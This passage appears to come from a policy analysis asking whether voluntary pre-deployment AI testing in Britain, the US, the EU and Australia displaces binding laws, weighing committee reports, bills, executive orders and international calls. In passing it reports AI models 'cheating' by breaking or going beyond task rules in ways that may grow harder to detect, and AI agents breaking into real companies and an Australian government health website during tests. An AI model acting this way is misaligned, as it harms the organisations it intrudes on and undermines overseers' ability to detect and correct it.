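Timing alone is even weaker evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone gives displacement in Britain a probability of 0.5, and that Britain would have lacked an AI law in late 2026 with a probability of 0.9 if displacement had occurred and 0.75 if it hadn't. The missing law should then raise that person's estimate only to about 0.55. An open statement by a minister that AISI made a law unnecessary would be much stronger evidence. If the probability of such a statement were 0.3 with displacement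 and 0.05 without, it would raise the estimate from 0.5 to about 0.86.

Some evidence from the Network's members counts against displacement. At least one member has adopted binding rules anyway, and legislators have cited an evaluator's lack of power as a reason for a law.

### Britain's missing bill

Labour won the 2024 election after promising binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful models. That November, technology secretary Peter Kyle said the planned bill would give developers' voluntary testing agreements legal force, which is what the Network's supporters hope for. The bill never appeared. According to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, members of the House of Lords have complained that Keir Starmer's government did not deliver it, and there has been no progress under his successor, Andy Burnham.

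British newspapers reported in 2025 that ministers had postponed the bill to stay in step with the Trump administration, and later that they wanted a broader bill that also covered copyright. Neither reason depends on AISI. Ministers were also keen on economic growth. In his reply to a Commons debate on AI safety that December, the minister began with Britain's future prosperity, new "AI growth zones" and more computing power for researchers (Parallel Parliament, 2025). A government with these priorities might well have delayed a law even without an evaluator.

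The best evidence that voluntary testing has displaced binding rules in Britain is still AI minister Kanishka Narayan's 2025 answer to a question about mandatory tests, in which he described AISI's voluntary ones. AISI's record evidently gave him something to offer in place of a bill, but it's much less clear that he would have proposed one otherwise. In evidence to a committee in 2026, published by UK Parliament, Narayan said that Britain could benefit from AI only if people trusted it enough to adopt it. That could support either a law or more voluntary testing.

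Parliament has mostly treated AISI's voluntary role as a reason to legislate. In September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* pointed out that developers deal with AISI voluntarily and that no British regulator can test an AI system before release or block it. The committee asked for a new AI bill and a single regulator.

A second committee, which covers business and science, went further in November with its report *Guardrails for Growth*. A summary by SCL, a British society for technology lawyers, lists ten weaknesses that the committee wants ministers to fix. They include:

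- the lack of a legal power to access models;
- the lack of independent checks on what developers claim about safety;
- weak controls on training, testing and use inside the company;
- the lack of a power to halt unsafe development or deployment.

Developers told the committee that they would not release unsafe models, but the committee found that companies set different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their systems meet them. It wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session.

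The committee described AISI as an internationally recognised centre of expertise and concluded that this expertise needs the backing of enforceable law. Having a good voluntary evaluator therefore did not reassure the MPs who examined the subject most closely, and AISI's dependence on consent gave them a specific gap to criticise. This is fairly good evidence that voluntary testing does not displace support for binding rules among legislators who specialise in AI. It is weaker evidence about ministers, who decide which bills get time in Parliament.

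Under the committee's plan, ministers would decide how much risk is acceptable, AISI would supply technical evidence without becoming the inspectorate, and a new regulator would enforce the rules. The regulator could pause risky training, delay or ban a release, and suspend a service. This division might help AISI stay on good terms with developers, although they would know its findings could lead to a ban.

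Burnham's government has not adopted the plan. On 30 November he announced to a committee of senior MPs a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. 10 Downing Street also promised to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would require essential services, data centres and IT providers to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Its announcement mentions another £500 million for testing advanced AI models, for cyber defence and for protecting public services, but no bill for the developers of such models.

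Britain is spending more on voluntary testing while two parliamentary committees ask for a law. This fits the displacement claim, but Burnham did not present the spending as a reason to wait.

Some of the pressure for a law comes from AISI's own findings. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) describes AISI's research on "cheating", in which a model breaks the rules of a task or goes beyond the task. AISI found that as models improve, their cheating may become harder to detect and more damaging. The article lists this behaviour among the reasons people in industry, universities and politics have called for slower development.

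It also describes a bill to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that could seriously damage Britain's security by getting around its authorities. The campaign group ControlAI drafted the bill, and Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it in September. Sobel also chairs the human rights committee, so the bill and the committee's report are not entirely independent signs of demand. Bills from individual MPs rarely become law, and this one lacks government support.

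### An American order and the bills against it

The American government has adopted voluntary testing but explicitly refused to go further. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 called for the White House framework, which lets developers give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before other trusted partners get it. According to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, the order states that the framework does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits.

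The administration probably chose a voluntary framework because it already opposed licensing. Displacement would instead mean that the availability of voluntary tests had made officials or legislators less willing to require them. The framework could still have that effect later, by giving opponents of a law an alternative to defend.

The administration kept its voluntary approach when the risks became more visible. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, reports that the White House completed the framework by its deadline, weeks after AI agents broke into real companies. The White House followed the framework in late September with the voluntary accord that six technology companies signed.

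Voluntary testing has not removed the demand in Congress for a law. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced in the House in June. It would require developers to report incidents, undergo independent audits and keep assessing their models' safety. It would also let the commerce secretary suspend the development or use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Obernolte introduced the bill after CAISI had completed more than 40 voluntary evaluations, but before the most alarming incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

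The American AI Security Act is more directly about testing. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it on 10 November. MeriTalk's account suggests that it would work as follows:

1. The Commerce Department writes the rules together with the Defense Department, the National Security Agency (NSA) and other officials.
2. A developer gives the NSA access to a model before its first release, and again before releasing a substantially modified version. The developer also hands over information about training, safety tests and release plans.
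3. The NSA has 30 days, with a possible extension of another 30, to check whether the model could enable serious cyber attacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons.
4. The developer generally has to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release. If the government misses its deadline, the developer can go ahead.

Gottheimer argues that voluntary testing cannot replace national security oversight. He also thinks outside testing companies lack the staff and security clearances to do the government's part of the job.

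The bill is a useful test of entrenchment because its drafters could have copied the existing voluntary terms. They dropped the most important one, the developer's right to refuse. They kept the 30-day figure, but this may be a coincidence, since a month is an obvious choice. Thirty days would be enough for every tier of AISI's tests except specialist red-teaming, which would probably need the extension.

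CAISI's role is uncertain. Under the bill, the NSA would examine the models, although CAISI is part of the Commerce Department and could help write the rules. Senator Mark Warner's proposed SAFE AI Act would be closer to a conversion, because NIST, CAISI's parent agency, would lead model testing and verification.

None of these bills has become law. The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. If Trump vetoed a testing bill, its supporters would need two-thirds of each chamber to override him. If every member voted and every Democrat was in favour, they would still need 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 31 in the House. Bipartisan support for the FRONTIER Act may also be weakening. The roundup cites a Politico report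 that Lori Trahan, a Democrat, was reworking the bill and that Obernolte had not agreed to her changes.

A president who has ruled out licensing is a much more obvious obstacle to an American law than CAISI is. Legislators who want mandatory testing have also cited the weakness of voluntary testing to argue for their bills, much as the British committees have.

### Members with binding powers or plans for them

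The EU's AI Office has had legal powers to evaluate models since August 2026, so membership of the Network evidently doesn't stop a government from gaining such powers. But because the AI Act is older than the Network, the EU is a poor test of whether the Network helps or hinders new laws.

A more useful test from now on will be whether the EU uses its powers. Voluntary cooperation could displace enforcement as well as legislation if officials decided that a helpful developer needn't face a formal investigation. cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* reports a related complaint from Matthias Spielkamp, director of the Berlin civil rights group AlgorithmWatch. He said that the EU and the United States could hold leading developers to account now if they consistently enforced European law and existing laws against hacking. He warned that a worldwide agreement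 would take years to negotiate and that companies could carry on undisturbed in the meantime. Spielkamp was criticising calls for a treaty, not the Network, but his argument suggests that proposals for binding rules can also delay enforcement.

Australia is a better test, because it joined the Network first and moved towards binding rules afterwards. On 10 November 2026, its government announced that it would legislate for every advanced AI company that wants to operate in the country. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), an analysis by an Australian law firm, sets out what companies would have to do:

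- keep security controls in place throughout development and use;
- identify and manage serious risks;
- allow independent evaluation of their models;
- report incidents to the government rapidly;
- publish a safety and security framework;
- adapt as the standards change.

A new regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties", and the Australian AI Safety Institute would advise it.

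The plan has no draft bill, starting date or definition of an advanced AI company, and it is unclear what an independent evaluation would involve. The law firm expects that the drafters will have to balance outside scrutiny against developers' wish to protect their models and commercial secrets. If developers won the right to decide what an evaluator may see, evaluations would still depend on their consent, even under a mandatory regime.

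The decision seems to have come mainly from an incident in which an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government health website, including a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The government called this unacceptable and OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It published the 18 recommendations of its review on the same day as the legislative plan. A parliamentary committee had already recommended all six duties in a letter to the prime minister on 12 October.

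Australia's institute therefore probably didn't cause the plan, but the government didn't treat the institute as a substitute for it. The institute made the plan easier to carry out, since the new regulator will have experienced technical advisers from the start. Australia had less to lose than Britain or the United States because it has no leading AI developer to protect.

| Member | Binding powers by early December 2026 | Best evidence for displacement | Best evidence against it |
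|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | None; two committees want a bill | A minister answered a question about mandatory tests by describing voluntary ones | Both committees cite AISI's lack of legal powers |
| United States | None in federal law; several bills | An order pairs voluntary access with a refusal of licensing | Members of both parties propose mandatory rules |
| European Union | Yes, since August 2026 | None evident | The powers exist, though the law predates the Network |
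| Australia | Planned, but not yet drafted | None evident | The government chose mandatory rules two years after the Network's launch |

The British committee, the Australian government and the sponsors of the American AI Security Act would all give enforcement to a body other than the existing evaluator. If they succeed, the change from voluntary to compulsory testing will differ from that in aviation, where the same organisation ran both the voluntary and the compulsory audits. AISI and its counterparts would remain technical advisers, and other officials would learn how to deal with a developer that refuses to cooperate.

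### Who signed the leaders' call

On 21 September 2026, Finnish president Alexander Stubb and Norwegian prime minister Jonas Gahr Støre launched a call for control of advanced AI, which gave governments an easy chance to support binding verification. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission. The signatories want United Nations members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and bring states together when models reach certain levels of ability. *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (Anews, 2026) reports that Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency.

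The call commits its signatories to little. They ask companies, rather than their own parliaments, to introduce "mandatory pre-deployment testing", and they promise only to explore creating an institution. The call creates no agency or testing regime and sets no thresholds (Hindustan Times, 2026). A government that wouldn't sign even this probably had a strong objection or a plan of its own.

Half of the Network's ten members signed. The table compares them by their part in the Network's joint tests.

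| Part in the joint tests | Signed | Did not sign |
|---|---|---|
| Led a test or ran models | Australia, European Union (through the Commission), Singapore | Britain, France, Japan, South Korea, United States |
| No documented runs | Canada, Kenya | None |

Canada and Kenya, the two members with no documented test runs, both signed, while five of the eight with more experience did not. Critics could see this as displacement, but if five of the ten members had signed at random, Canada and Kenya would both have been among them 22% of the time. The members that didn't sign also include the United States, Britain and France, which are home to OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Mistral. Countries with important developers tend to have stronger evaluators and more to lose from inspections, and ten cases are too few to tell these explanations apart.

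Supporters could instead point out that four of the Network's nine member countries signed (44%), compared with 16 of the other 184 UN members (9%). Membership evidently doesn't make governments hostile to verification. But it may not make them more supportive either, because the Network's members are mostly rich countries that were already interested in AI, and half of the 16 other signatories belong to the EU.

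Refusing to sign also doesn't always mean opposing binding rules. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, lists the powers that did not sign and notes that Burnham said the same week he wanted to broker a global agreement himself. France launched its own call in November. The United States had its White House accord and was also talking directly to China. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* reports that senior American and Chinese leaders met on 20 September and pledged further talks on AI safety, days before their presidents were due to meet.

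These choices fit Shaffer and Pollack's argument that powerful states favour whichever forum suits them. They also show that the Network matters little to some members' diplomacy. Britain coordinates the Network, but Burnham preferred the G20, whose presidency Britain would hold in 2027.

### The Paris Call and the Manchester Compact

France's initiative brought companies and governments together. In the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), published on 9 November, the signatories affirm a "common responsibility" for building AI that is safe, useful and widely available. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that seven companies signed, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Developers promised to disclose known risks and plan ways to interrupt their models. Evaluations would cover malicious use and loss of control, and a public directory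 would hold the non-sensitive results. The French announcement included no timetable or penalties.

According to the same report, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, cited the expertise of her country's AI safety institute and called for governments to cooperate more on assessing risk. She added that states could oversee models in different ways. This is perhaps the closest any leader of a member country has come to offering technical cooperation in place of common rules. But the evidence is a brief news summary, and countries can share test methods and still disagree about law for reasons unrelated to their institutes.

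Burnham hopes that G20 leaders will agree on a more ambitious "Manchester Compact" on AI safety at their summit in the city, which IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* dates to 27 and 28 November 2027. AISI is due to publish proposed technical standards before the G20's earlier meeting in Miami, and Burnham has offered AISI's expertise to other countries.

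This is the best current example of how an evaluator could help. AISI briefed Burnham on the risks before he called for an agreement, so its advice seems to have raised political pressure. Its standards may also give negotiators a text to start from. China is in the G20 but not the Network, so G20 talks would bring AISI's methods into negotiations with a rival. However, the credit would belong to AISI rather than the Network, which Burnham's announcement doesn't mention. G20 leaders also normally make political commitments without legal force, so the Compact could easily be another piece of soft law.

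It could also delay a British law. Ministers might argue that Britain should wait to see what other countries accept, which would take until the end of 2027. They have already rejected a "kill switch" for shutting down a model in an emergency. A writer on Mondaq commented that one would work only with international agreement, and ministers could say the same about many other rules.

*Guardrails for Growth* seems to have anticipated this. It asked ministers to publish their aims for the G20 presidency within three months, including an assessment of options for a treaty, but insisted that the search for an international agreement must not delay safeguards at home. Britain has so far lacked direct evidence of displacement, but a minister citing the Compact or AISI's standards as a reason to postpone a bill would provide it.

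### Incidents, elections and China

The security incidents of 2026 explain much of the new demand for binding rules. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed that their models had hacked other organisations during tests, and the leaders' call refers to such cases. Every member of the Network learned of the incidents at about the same time, so the incidents can explain why so many proposals appeared after July, but not why Australia chose a mandatory regime while the White House preferred a voluntary one.

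The AI break-ins also make displacement harder to detect, because news of them is raising support for a law and could mask an effect as large as the one in the carbon tax experiments. The calmer period between the Network's launch and July 2026 is therefore more informative. Britain's bill stalled during that period. Displacement could explain the delay, but so could the reported wish to please Washington or the argument over copyright.

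Britain may soon provide another test of how much incidents matter. Burnham told MPs that the government was treating a cyber attack on its welfare department as AI-enabled, although investigators had not established who was responsible. He also said the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. If incidents matter most, Britain will probably start to move in Australia's direction.

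Elections have mattered more in the United States. In one exit poll, 56% of voters said that AI and data centres were a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, and voters approved more than 40 local or state measures to restrict data centres. The poll question combined AI with data centres, which can also raise electricity prices, so it's hard to tell how many voters cared about testing models. Gottheimer announced his bill on 18 September, more than six weeks before the vote, so the result can't explain why he wrote it, but it may well determine whether the bill gets a hearing.

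Competition with China gives American politicians a reason not to slow down their own developers, and members of a new House caucus on AI safety want to reduce AI's dangers without giving up American leadership. But the competition can also make mandatory tests look like a normal security measure. Gottheimer, for example, announced his testing bill together with another that would keep Chinese open-weight models off government devices.

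Much of Congress's attention has gone instead to limiting chip sales. In November, after a scandal over the chip maker Nvidia and a suspected Chinese intelligence asset, members of both parties tried to use the yearly defence bill to limit sales of advanced chips to China. Such limits are binding and need no cooperation from AI developers or evaluators. They may give officials practice in tracking chips, which a treaty on computing power would require, but they also give China another reason to distrust American proposals for inspection.
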